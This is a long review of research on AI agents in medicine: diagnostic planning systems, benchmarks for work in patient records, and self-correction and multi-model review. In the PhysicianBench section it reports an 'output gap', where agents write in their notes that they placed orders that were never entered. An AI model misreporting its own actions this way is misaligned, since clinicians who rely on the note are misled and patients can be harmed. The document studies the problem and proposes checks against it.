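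Decision2Care chooses one step at a time. In each round, a model assigns a probability to every available action, and a fixed rule selects the most probable one. The researchers can also ask for the probability of each disease after every action, which shows when the model favors a diagnosis too early, an error called premature closure. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, even though the gallbladder was gone. It gave only 0.05 to a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan, so an agent that stopped at the history would have made the wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

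We can use the belief equation to estimate how strong that last piece of evidence was. A probability of 0.45 equals odds of about 0.8 to 1, and 0.96 equals odds of 24 to 1. If the patient's condition did not change between the scans, an update this large is correct only if the finding is about 29 times as likely in a patient with a clot as in one without.

Across all admissions, the correct disease ranked first in 71.4% of runs from the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. Gathering information clearly helped, but for some diseases most of the benefit came from very few tests. When Bao and colleagues withheld the results for two pancreatic enzymes, accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 points. Withholding the scans or the routine blood tests made no difference, so a good plan for these patients is largely one that includes the enzyme tests.

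### Microsoft's simulated panel of physicians

Planning should matter more when the list of possible diseases is long and no single test gives the answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI, 2025) tested this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

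A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In pilot runs, the gatekeeper had replied "not available", which was a clue that the agent was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The software also adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit.

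Microsoft's planning system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favorite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
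- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In one version, it receives the estimated cost of an order and can then cancel tests.

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
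| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models, all since superseded, attempted all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a targeted blood test, for a total of $795.

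On average, though, a single panel with no budget reduced o3's costs by 40%, but the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The gain was significant for every other model except o4-mini, and it was largest for the weaker ones. A current model might therefore gain little accuracy from such a panel, although it could still order fewer unnecessary tests.

The 21 physicians who scored 20% were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban these, because the published answers are online. But a doctor with a puzzling case would normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. The comparison therefore shows that the system solves rare cases better than a generalist working from memory, but not how it compares with a hospital.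 Bao and colleagues report that a system that simulates a panel of physicians has also been more accurate than generalists on emergency department encounters, which are closer to everyday work.

### Google's AMIE: planning over several visits

Microsoft's test ends with a diagnosis, but treatment can last for months and needs repeated changes of plan. Google's research system AMIE divides this work between two agents built on Gemini models.

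The dialogue agent chats with the patient and replies within seconds. It keeps a summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next. The planning agent takes about 80 seconds to produce a plan, and the dialogue agent uses the latest finished plan in the meantime. The planning agent writes up to five search queries, which the software uses to select about six guidelines from a collection of 627. Meanwhile, it drafts four plans without the guidelines. It then reads the guidelines in full and merges the drafts into one plan with citations. Because AMIE reads guidelines as text, a clinic could switch guidelines by changing the documents, whereas a fixed pathway would need new code.

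Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

At the first visit, the specialists rated 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the physicians' plans as appropriate overall. The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits, which test whether a planner can revise a plan. But at every visit, AMIE's treatment instructions were specific enough more often than the physicians', by at least 20 percentage points, and were more often in line with the guidelines.

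This last result partly reflects the design, because the case writers based every scenario on British guidelines while the physicians practiced in Canada and India. The schedule may have helped the physicians, since visits set weeks or months apart took place one or two days apart, which gave them less time to forget the patient. The script supplied both sides with new test results at the start of the next visit, so the study tests how a planner uses a result but not what it does when the result is late or the patient never returns.

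### Comparisons with and without a plan

Researchers could test whether planning itself helps by running the same model with and without a plan, keeping the patients, tools and computing time the same. The studies above include comparisons that come close to this test.

During the design of AMIE, Palepu and colleagues used 20 practice scenarios to compare ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning in a fixed structure, and structured reasoning with four draft plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each plan with one written by a human expert. The fixed structure improved the results, and the drafts improved them further. But writing and merging four drafts takes more computing than writing one plan, which may explain some of the gain. Using Gemini as the judge is also a problem, because Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges tend to favor long answers and text from models like themselves.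 Under all three methods, it rated the AI's plan above the expert's on average 75% to 95% of the time.

The Microsoft comparison keeps the model constant, but it replaces a minimal prompt with five roles and a debate. The improvement could come from the list of hypotheses, the challenger or more reasoning. Removing one role at a time would help separate these explanations.

Decision2Care does not write a plan. It was as accurate as MIRA-v2 running GPT-OSS-120B, and 3 to 5 points less accurate than MIRA-v2 running the two stronger models. The systems run on different models, so the shortfall may be unrelated to planning. For common emergencies, at least, an agent can apparently choose one test at a time without a written plan and lose little accuracy. Decision2Care is also much faster, taking a median of 2.2 seconds per patient compared with more than 90 for MIRA-v2.

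EHRAgent included a cleaner test, which removed the step of locating the information. That step is a form of planning, and accuracy fell sharply without it, but the task was to answer questions about records, not to decide on a patient's care.

### From test cases to patients

A planner that solves puzzle cases could still do harm in an ordinary clinic. Every patient in the Microsoft study had a disease notable enough to publish, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose healthy people. To use invented figures, suppose an agent orders the hormone test for everyone with headaches, and the test detects 95% of tumors but also flags 5% of people without one. If 10 out of 10,000 patients have the tumor, the test will find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500 others, many of whom may then have a scan they don't need. If half the patients had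 the tumor, as might happen in a set of teaching cases, 95% of the positive results would be correct.

The price of a test also leaves out much of what matters to patients, including pain, risk and delay. A plan to order three cheap tests one after another may cost less than a single scan but take four days longer, which could be fatal for a patient with a clot in the lungs. None of these studies made the agent wait for a result while the patient's condition changed.

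The studies also did not measure whether patients recovered sooner or lived longer. Bao and colleagues came closest. In their comparison, reviewers judged that Decision2Care's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the care patients had received on their first day in hospital. But no patient received the drugs that Decision2Care chose, and doctors may have had good but unrecorded reasons to depart from a guideline, such as a patient's refusal.

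## How reliably do agents carry out tasks in patient records?

Most of the planning studies graded a diagnosis or a written plan. On a ward, someone also has to find the facts in the record, enter the orders and write the note, and any of these can go wrong even when the plan is sound. Researchers test these steps by giving an agent a task in a copy of a record system filled with patient data, then checking what it found and wrote.

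### MedAgentBench: single operations

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built at Stanford with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks. Clinicians wrote the tasks from ten templates, so the test covers only ten kinds of work. Most tasks are a single operation, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85.33% of those that only required finding information, but 54.00% of those that required an action such as placing an order.

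The software checks each request that would change the record against fixed rules but never carries it out, so an agent can't place an order and then work with the changed record. The scores are also out of date. Anthropic has since tested Claude Opus 4.5 on MedAgentBench and presents the model as a major step forward on medical tasks, so 69.67% is not the current best. A later version, MedAgentBench V2, gave the agent a memory.

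### PhysicianBench: whole consultations

PhysicianBench, released in May 2026, has much longer tasks and carries out the agent's orders. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies in writing. They started with 185 candidate cases and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and more than one source of data in the record. The tasks cover 21 specialties and average 27 tool calls.

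The records come from real patients, but the researchers changed them to protect privacy. They shifted dates and laboratory values, replaced names, removed some diagnoses and drugs, and added plausible but irrelevant ones. A language model rewrote the clinical notes. Eleven physicians, most of them in internal medicine, then confirmed that each task still matched the specialist's original answer and that the values agreed with the record.

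Liu and colleagues grade each run at several checkpoints, 670 in total. To check an order, a program searches the record after the run for an entry added during the run with the right drug, dose range and frequency. To check a calculated value, such as a stroke risk score, the program works out the correct answer from the record, and a language model extracts the agent's answer from its note for comparison. A language model also grades most of the reasoning and documentation against a written list of requirements.

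An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, so a failed run may still be mostly correct. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent checkpoints would complete only 48% of such tasks.

The researchers ran each of 12 models three times on every task. The table shows the seven that scored highest.

| Model | Tasks completed in a single run (pass@1) | Tasks completed in all three runs (pass^3) | Average tool calls |
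|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |

The other five models completed between 5.3% and 16.7% of tasks in a single run.

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 to find out why GPT-5.5 did so much better. GPT-5.5 searched more and reported the record's contents more accurately. In one case, Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a type of stomach acid drug, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. But more searching does not guarantee a better result, since Kimi-K2.6 made about as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks.

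GPT-5.5's score varied by only about one point between runs, but every run used the same 100 tasks. A different set of 100 could plausibly have moved the score by eight points in either direction. Scores for single specialties are even less precise because they rest on fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 59.0% on 13 endocrinology tasks and 29.2% on eight tasks in kidney and urinary medicine.

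### What three runs reveal about reliability

An agent can complete a task in one run and fail at it in the next, because a language model's output varies. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run, pass^k is the share it completes in all of k runs, and pass@k is the share it completes in at least one of k runs.

GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in a row on 28% of the tasks. If it had the same 46.3% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 10% (0.463³ ≈ 0.10), so the tasks must differ a great deal in difficulty for this model.

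The published scores also make it possible to work out how many tasks GPT-5.5 completed once, twice or never, but the formulas in the paper need correcting first. For a task with c successes in n runs, the paper gives:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = cᵏ / nᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three runs and k = 3, the first formula gives 1 to any task with at least one success and 0 to the rest. The average over 100 tasks must therefore be a whole percentage, but the paper reports a pass@3 of 57.4% for GPT-5.5. The second formula gives partial credit to a task with one or two successes, so it would rarely produce a whole percentage, yet all 12 reported pass^3 scores are whole. These scores fit the simpler definition on the benchmark's website, which counts only tasks where all three runs succeed.

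The reported pass@3 scores fit a different formula, 1 − (1 − c/3)³. With this formula, each of the 12 models has a single set of task counts that reproduces all three of its scores. The table shows the counts for GPT-5.5.

| Successes in three runs | Expected tasks if all were equally difficult | Tasks for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 38 |
| One | 40 | 13 |
| Two | 35 | 21 |
| Three | 10 | 28 |

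GPT-5.5 completed 62 of the 100 tasks at least once, more than the 57.4% in the paper. For two-thirds of the tasks, it succeeded in either all three runs or none. If it completed a task in one run, it had about a 76% chance of completing it in another, compared with about 21% if it failed.

An agent can complete a task three times in a row and still be unreliable. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 28 tasks would probably fail in a fourth or fifth run. The 62 tasks are even less reassuring for a hospital, because without an answer key the staff can't tell which of the three runs was right.

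The 38 tasks that GPT-5.5 never completed could be too hard for it, or the grading could reject reasonable answers, since specialists often disagree about treatment. Scores for physicians working on the same tasks under the same rules would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include any.

### How the runs fail

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four types. The examples in the table come from one task, about a woman with adrenal insufficiency whose symptoms are getting worse. Her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol, so she takes tablets to replace it.

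| Type of checkpoint | Example | Share of GPT-5.5's failures | Average share, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Find the cause of her condition and her current dose | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | Decide whether the dose is high enough | 42.5% | 50.4% |
| Action execution | Place a referral to cardiology | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Documentation | Write a plan that covers every required point | 28.1% | 18.4% |

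Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they are not adjusted for the number of checkpoints of each type. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test clinical reasoning, so an agent equally likely to fail at any of the six would also have half its failures there.

In the detailed comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out something the grading required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

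The adrenal task, however, produced one of the rare wrong conclusions. Adrenal insufficiency has a primary form, in which the glands are damaged, and a secondary form, in which they lack a signal from the pituitary gland. This patient had the secondary form, in which the glands still make aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. Her list of diagnoses did not specify the form, but a note of a telephone call described it as secondary and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids.

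Opus 4.6 retrieved that note and called it "very informative", but its plan stated that she had the primary form, citing a high level of renin, a substance that helps control blood pressure. It recommended fludrocortisone, which acts like aldosterone. She did not need the drug, which can raise blood pressure, and hers was already high. After 44 tool calls, the run had passed two of six checkpoints. A reviewer who checked only the search log might have missed the mistake, because the log would show that the agent had found the right note.

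### The output gap

In both models, the most common failure in carrying out actions was what Liu and colleagues call an output gap, in which the agent describes the right order in its note but does not place it. For example, the agent may write that it has ordered a scan of the patient's arteries when radiology has received no request, and the next doctor to read the note may wait for a result that isn't coming.

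A reviewer who reads only the note will find nothing wrong with it. PhysicianBench detects the missing order because its program searches the record itself. A hospital could do something similar by showing the doctor, alongside the agent's note, a list of the orders in the record. If an agent has no ordering tool, it should write in its note that it recommends a scan, so that nobody assumes it has ordered one.

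Whether an order is missing is not always obvious. Liu and colleagues count the cardiology referral in the adrenal task as an output gap and describe the referral as urgent. But in the published parts of the plan, Opus 4.6 recommends it only if the patient's blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks. The agent may have decided to wait, which could be poor clinical judgement but is different from forgetting to place an order.

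### Searching FHIR records

Data retrieval caused the smallest share of failures in PhysicianBench, but it can be difficult in larger records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval separately with 2,931 questions, each about a single patient. The questions came from an earlier collection based on material from more than 200 healthcare professionals. The records came from real patients, with identifying details removed, and averaged about 9,000 FHIR entries each. Written out in full, such a record takes up about 3 million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), so an agent has to search it.

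The best agent used o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and answered 50% of the questions correctly. It could search repeatedly and write code to process the results. Three other models with the same tools scored between 44% and 47%. When it could not write code, the o4-mini agent found slightly more of the relevant entries but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. EHRAgent's accuracy also fell sharply without code.

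Some of the mistakes had little to do with medicine. One question was how often staff had recorded the output from a patient's ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen. The correct answer was 68, but the agent answered zero because it searched the entries for procedures, while the system stored these measurements as observations.

For another question, about a patient's breathing rate, the agent searched with a widely used standard code and found nothing because this dataset had its own code for breathing rate. In a third case, the agent tried to count prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid. Its program looked for the drug's name in the prescriptions themselves, but each prescription only linked to a separate entry containing the name, so the program again returned zero.

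In each case, a failed search looked like a fact about the patient. An agent that checks for drug interactions could make the same mistake and report that a patient takes no interacting drug. But an agent can't treat every empty result as an error, because about 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty correct answer. It has to check whether it searched the right type of entry with the right code.

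Newer models may do this better, and Lee and colleagues limited every model to a context window of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards. But a model can't know a hospital's local codes from its medical training. Before using an agent, a hospital could test it with questions about its own records that the staff already know the answers to. EHR-RobustGym tests agents on a related problem, records with missing or contradictory evidence.

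### MedCTA: images and tools

In *MedCTA*, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks that involve scans or microscope slides, which PhysicianBench and FHIR-AgentBench do not contain. The agent has five tools for jobs such as describing an image, reading the text in it or searching for information. Each task takes two to four steps, and the agent has to work out which tools to use.

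The best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 31.5%. To test how much of the failure came from choosing tools, the researchers gave three models the correct sequence of tools for each task but left them to write the tool inputs and the final answer.

| Model | Score when it chooses the tools | Score with the correct sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 49.5% |

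Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models have medical ability they fail to use when they must control the tools themselves. That is probably true, but the test software may be part of the problem. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it looked at the image and answered without any tools, higher than it scored even with the correct sequence. Errors in the format of tool calls or in the connection to the tools affected 64.2% of runs. The software used ReAct-style prompts, whereas PhysicianBench uses the structured tool calls built into current models. The same models might make fewer of these errors with different software.

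On MedCTA, 99.2% of runs also used fewer tool calls than the reference solution. This is not always a fault, because a model that can read an image itself may not need a tool to describe it. Not all the tasks resemble clinical work, and one involves comparing the kidneys of normal and genetically altered mouse embryos. MedCTA is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in how an agent uses tools than for predicting how often it would misread a patient's scan.

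### Scores for newer models

The PhysicianBench leaderboard lists the same 12 models as the paper, none of them released since May 2026. Its scores could go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 27.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, released in April, completed 46.3%. But newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

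Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, a broader ranking that covers newer models, places Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58. The score is a weighted average across six abilities, including medical knowledge, reasoning over long documents and general tool use. The index does not test whether an agent can navigate a patient record and place the right orders, so this score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 46.3%.

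### From benchmark scores to patients

PhysicianBench bases its correct answers on what a specialist recommended. It does not record whether the original patient got better, so an agent can pass by repeating advice that did not work. An agent can also fail with a different plan that would have worked as well as the specialist's.

The score also treats all failures alike, whether the agent omits a follow-up date or recommends a harmful drug. A pass@1 of 46.3% therefore does not mean the agent would have harmed the patients in the other 53.7% of runs. To estimate harm, researchers would need to grade how serious each mistake was and how likely a clinician would be to catch it.

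An agent can reach a correct answer through a flawed investigation. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 agent systems on patient records, and the best reached 76.1% accuracy. Counting only correct answers backed by a sound investigation lowered scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking. An agent that skips a check may still reach the right answer for one patient but miss a dangerous result in the next.

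Benchmark instructions are also clearer than many requests in a clinic. The instructions for the adrenal task were to determine whether the condition was primary or secondary, and they included the normal range for the daily dose and a list of what the plan should contain. A busy doctor might write "still tired, is her dose OK?" *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of record access leave out indirect references and details carried over from previous messages. An agent that does well with complete instructions may do worse when it has to work out what the doctor means.

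These scores also don't measure whether an agent saves time. The plan in the adrenal task was about 14,000 characters long, and a doctor would have had to read it closely to notice the wrong diagnosis. Checking it against the record could take longer than writing a short plan.

In *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers label each result by the kind of evidence it provides. They describe three levels: tests of the model's medical knowledge, tests of the agent on tasks that involve tools and several steps, and simulations of a workflow, with interruptions and handovers to staff. They warn that even good results at the third level do not show that an agent saves time, reduces workload or makes patients safer. Supporting those claims requires prospective studies, which follow clinicians as they use an agent at work.

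## Can an agent find its own mistakes by reflecting?

Checking an agent's work can cost a doctor more time than the agent saves, so developers try to have the software find its own mistakes first. They call this reflection, but the word covers four different procedures:

- **Rereading.** The model receives its own answer and looks for faults in it.
- **Reacting to an outside signal.** The agent changes course after something other than the model reports a problem, such as a database that rejects a query.
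- **Review by a second model.** Another model criticizes or rewrites the answer.
- **Written lessons.** After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again.

Suppose the agent in the apixaban case recommends the wrong dose because it found only the old creatinine result. It won't notice the error by rereading its answer, because the dose fits the rule for that result. A second model given the same answer and search results will probably agree. To find the newer result, the agent would have to search the record again.

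### Self-Refine: one model as writer and critic

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write an answer, criticize it and revise it. For a request x, the model M first writes an answer:

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

Here p_gen is a prompt with worked examples. The same model then receives the request and its latest answer, yₜ, with a different prompt, and writes feedback:

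fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)

The examples in this second prompt show feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a change. With a third prompt, the model reads every earlier draft and comment and writes a new version:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The cycle ends when the answer meets a stopping condition, or after four rounds at most.

How much this helped depended on the task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, revision raised its score from 15% to 45%. On mathematical word problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%. About a quarter of ChatGPT's first answers to these problems were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so it noticed at most about a quarter of its mistakes. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than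 five points.

A missing word is easy to find by checking the sentence against the list of required words, whereas a wrong step in a calculation can look as convincing as a right one. The same probably applies to clinical plans. An agent with a checklist of what a plan must contain could notice that it left out the monitoring schedule, and such omissions were common in PhysicianBench. It is less likely to notice that it has mistaken one form of adrenal insufficiency for another, because the rest of its plan follows from the mistake.

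### Reflexion: a written lesson after failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that can attempt the same task several times. An actor, such as a ReAct agent, makes the first attempt. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often only as pass or fail. A language model then reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short lesson, for instance that an early action was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. The software stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the lesson in its context. It usually keeps only the last one to three lessons.

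In the household game ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule. The agent wrote a lesson if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. After 12 trials, it had completed 130 of 134 tasks. A ReAct agent that could also start again, but wrote no lessons, stopped improving after six or seven trials.

The test on HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions, gave the agent more help. After each attempt, the software compared the answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it matched. The agent retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The lessons also helped. In one comparison, agents that read a lesson improved by eight percentage points more than agents that saw only their previous attempt, though both groups knew that the attempt had failed.

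A clinical agent rarely has that knowledge when it needs it. Nobody has an answer key for a new patient, and the consequences of a wrong dose may take days to appear. The agent also can't return the patient to their earlier condition and try again. Lessons from one patient might still help with the next, which raises the question of what an agent should store.

### What happens without outside feedback

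In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. The models struggled, and sometimes performed worse after the attempt. This agrees with Self-Refine's results on mathematics. An instruction to look for mistakes contains no information about whether the answer has one, so a model may accept a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

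These findings are from 2023 models. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chance to correct themselves. This could make reviewing the finished answer more useful, because the model is better at spotting errors, or less useful, because it has already corrected the errors it can detect. Researchers have tested self-review in much newer models using a benchmark built from specialist consultations.

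### NOHARM: self-review compared with review by another model

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built the benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. For each case, physicians rated possible actions from harmful to necessary. The 4,249 actions include tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. A model can therefore err by recommending something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (omission).

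In tests from 2026, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

The main score combines precision, P, which falls when the model recommends harmful actions, with recall, R, which falls when it omits necessary ones:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

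Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors eight times as much.

Wu and colleagues then arranged leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three ways. In self-review, a model revised its own advice. In a serial chain, a second model revised the first model's advice. In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and one combined their answers. With the same final reviewer and the same number of steps, advice scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the reviewer worked on another model's advice than when it worked on its own.

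The 2.6-point difference is modest, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more. Some combinations scored no better than the best single model, and Wu and colleagues warn that a careless combination can do worse. A hospital with one strong model and one weak one should therefore be wary of making the weak one the final reviewer. The difference also appears to be in the combined F1 score, so it doesn't directly show how many harmful recommendations were avoided.

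Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can catch another's. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about diagnosis. They attribute most of the benefit of mixed-vendor teams to the variety of vendors, and find that models in single-vendor teams tend to fail together. If so, several copies of one model playing different specialists are likely to catch fewer of each other's mistakes than their different roles suggest.

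### Councils of models on eye cases

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested a more elaborate form of review on 100 invented eye cases. They used councils of four models, each from a different developer. The models in a council first answered separately, then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written each one. One of the four, the chair, read the answers and rankings and wrote the final answer. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in any council, graded the results against answers from human experts.

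| Council | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council | Potentially harmful answers, members' average | Potentially harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The councils did much better than their average member, but a hospital could use the best member alone. GPT-5.2, a member of the council of fast models, gave potentially harmful answers about 9% of the time on its own, compared with 16% for the council. GPT-5.2's management plans were also more complete than the council's. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may dilute a strong model's answer.

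Their data also make it possible to estimate how often a council replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. They report the overlap between the cases that the members and the council got right, as a Jaccard index:

J = |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

For the flagship models, council members gave 363 correct diagnoses in 400 attempts. The council gave 380, counting its answer once for each member. The reported overlap of 0.915 between these two sets of correct answers implies that both were right in about 355 comparisons. The council was therefore wrong in about eight comparisons where a member had been right, and right in about 25 where a member had been wrong.

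By the same calculation, deliberation across all three councils corrected about 103 wrong diagnoses and lost about 17 right ones, or about six corrections for each mistake it introduced. The ratio might be lower on harder cases than these, where the members are less likely to outvote a mistake.

Councils seem to be better at removing bad advice than at adding what all their members left out. Harmful answers that involved a wrong recommendation fell from about 17% of all answers with individual models to about 6% with councils, while answers that were harmful only because of omissions fell from about 14% to about 10%. Omissions therefore made up a larger share of the councils' harmful answers (60.4%, compared with 44.5% for individual models). Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may discard useful points on which its members disagree.

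Each council answer took nine model runs: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis. The study did not compare councils with one model given nine runs on the same case, so some of the benefit may come from extra computing rather than from disagreement between models. The harm ratings are also less certain than the diagnoses. Opus 4.6 rated 22.5% of the flagship models' individual answers as potentially harmful, while a second grading model, o4-mini, rated 33.2% that way. However, o4-mini also found that councils did less harm than their average member. The cases supplied the history and examination findings in advance, so no council had to notice that a result was missing from a record.

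### VentAgent: a separate auditor for ventilator settings

In the systems above, the reviewer usually sees a finished answer. *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) instead has an auditor that checks each stage of a decision. The system is designed to adjust a ventilator for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. These patients need enough oxygen, but high pressure can injure their lungs.

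One agent describes the patient's condition, others propose settings, and a coordinator chooses between them. An audit agent checks the output of each stage for factual errors, contradictions and missing safety limits. If it finds a problem, it reruns the stage or replaces the output. For example, it might block a larger breath volume for a patient whose lungs an earlier stage described as stiff. It can detect that contradiction because it has access to the measurements and the earlier description as well as the proposed setting.

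The auditor rarely intervened in mild cases, but in severe cases it corrected 11.5% of outputs at the planning stage. Most of the errors it caught there were contradictions. Removing the auditor lowered the oxygenation score for severe patients from 2,181 to 2,115, or about 3%, and the lung-protection score by about 7%. These effects are small. The complete system scored 2,240 on oxygenation in severe patients in another comparison in the same work, and the gap between its two scores is almost as large as the drop from removing the auditor.

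An intervention rate also doesn't show whether the interventions were right. To judge that, researchers need to know how many sound plans the auditor made worse. The auditor also didn't stop every unsafe setting, and breath volumes still broke the safety limit at a rate of 1.19%.

VentAgent also provides some evidence on written lessons. The researchers ran Reflexion and ReAct on the same simulated patients with the same model (GPT-4o mini, now old), and Reflexion's oxygenation scores were 13% to 14% higher at every level of severity. A ventilator suits this method because the patient's measurements show the effect of each change. The agent received new measurements every 30 minutes, so it could compare what it expected with what happened.

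Hao and colleagues tested VentAgent only on computer-simulated patients, and they propose a mechanical test lung as the next step. They say that VentAgent should keep a human in the loop, and that any clinical version would need physical limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software.

### The arithmetic of a checker

A checker's value depends on what it misses and how often it flags good advice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a checker flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the 900 correct ones. It catches 60 errors, misses 40 and raises 45 false alarms.

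This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that half the errors have a cause that also affects the checker, such as an outdated guideline that both models learned in training. The checker then catches none of those and 60% of the other 50, or 30 in total.

| | Checker can see every type of error | Checker is blind to half the errors |
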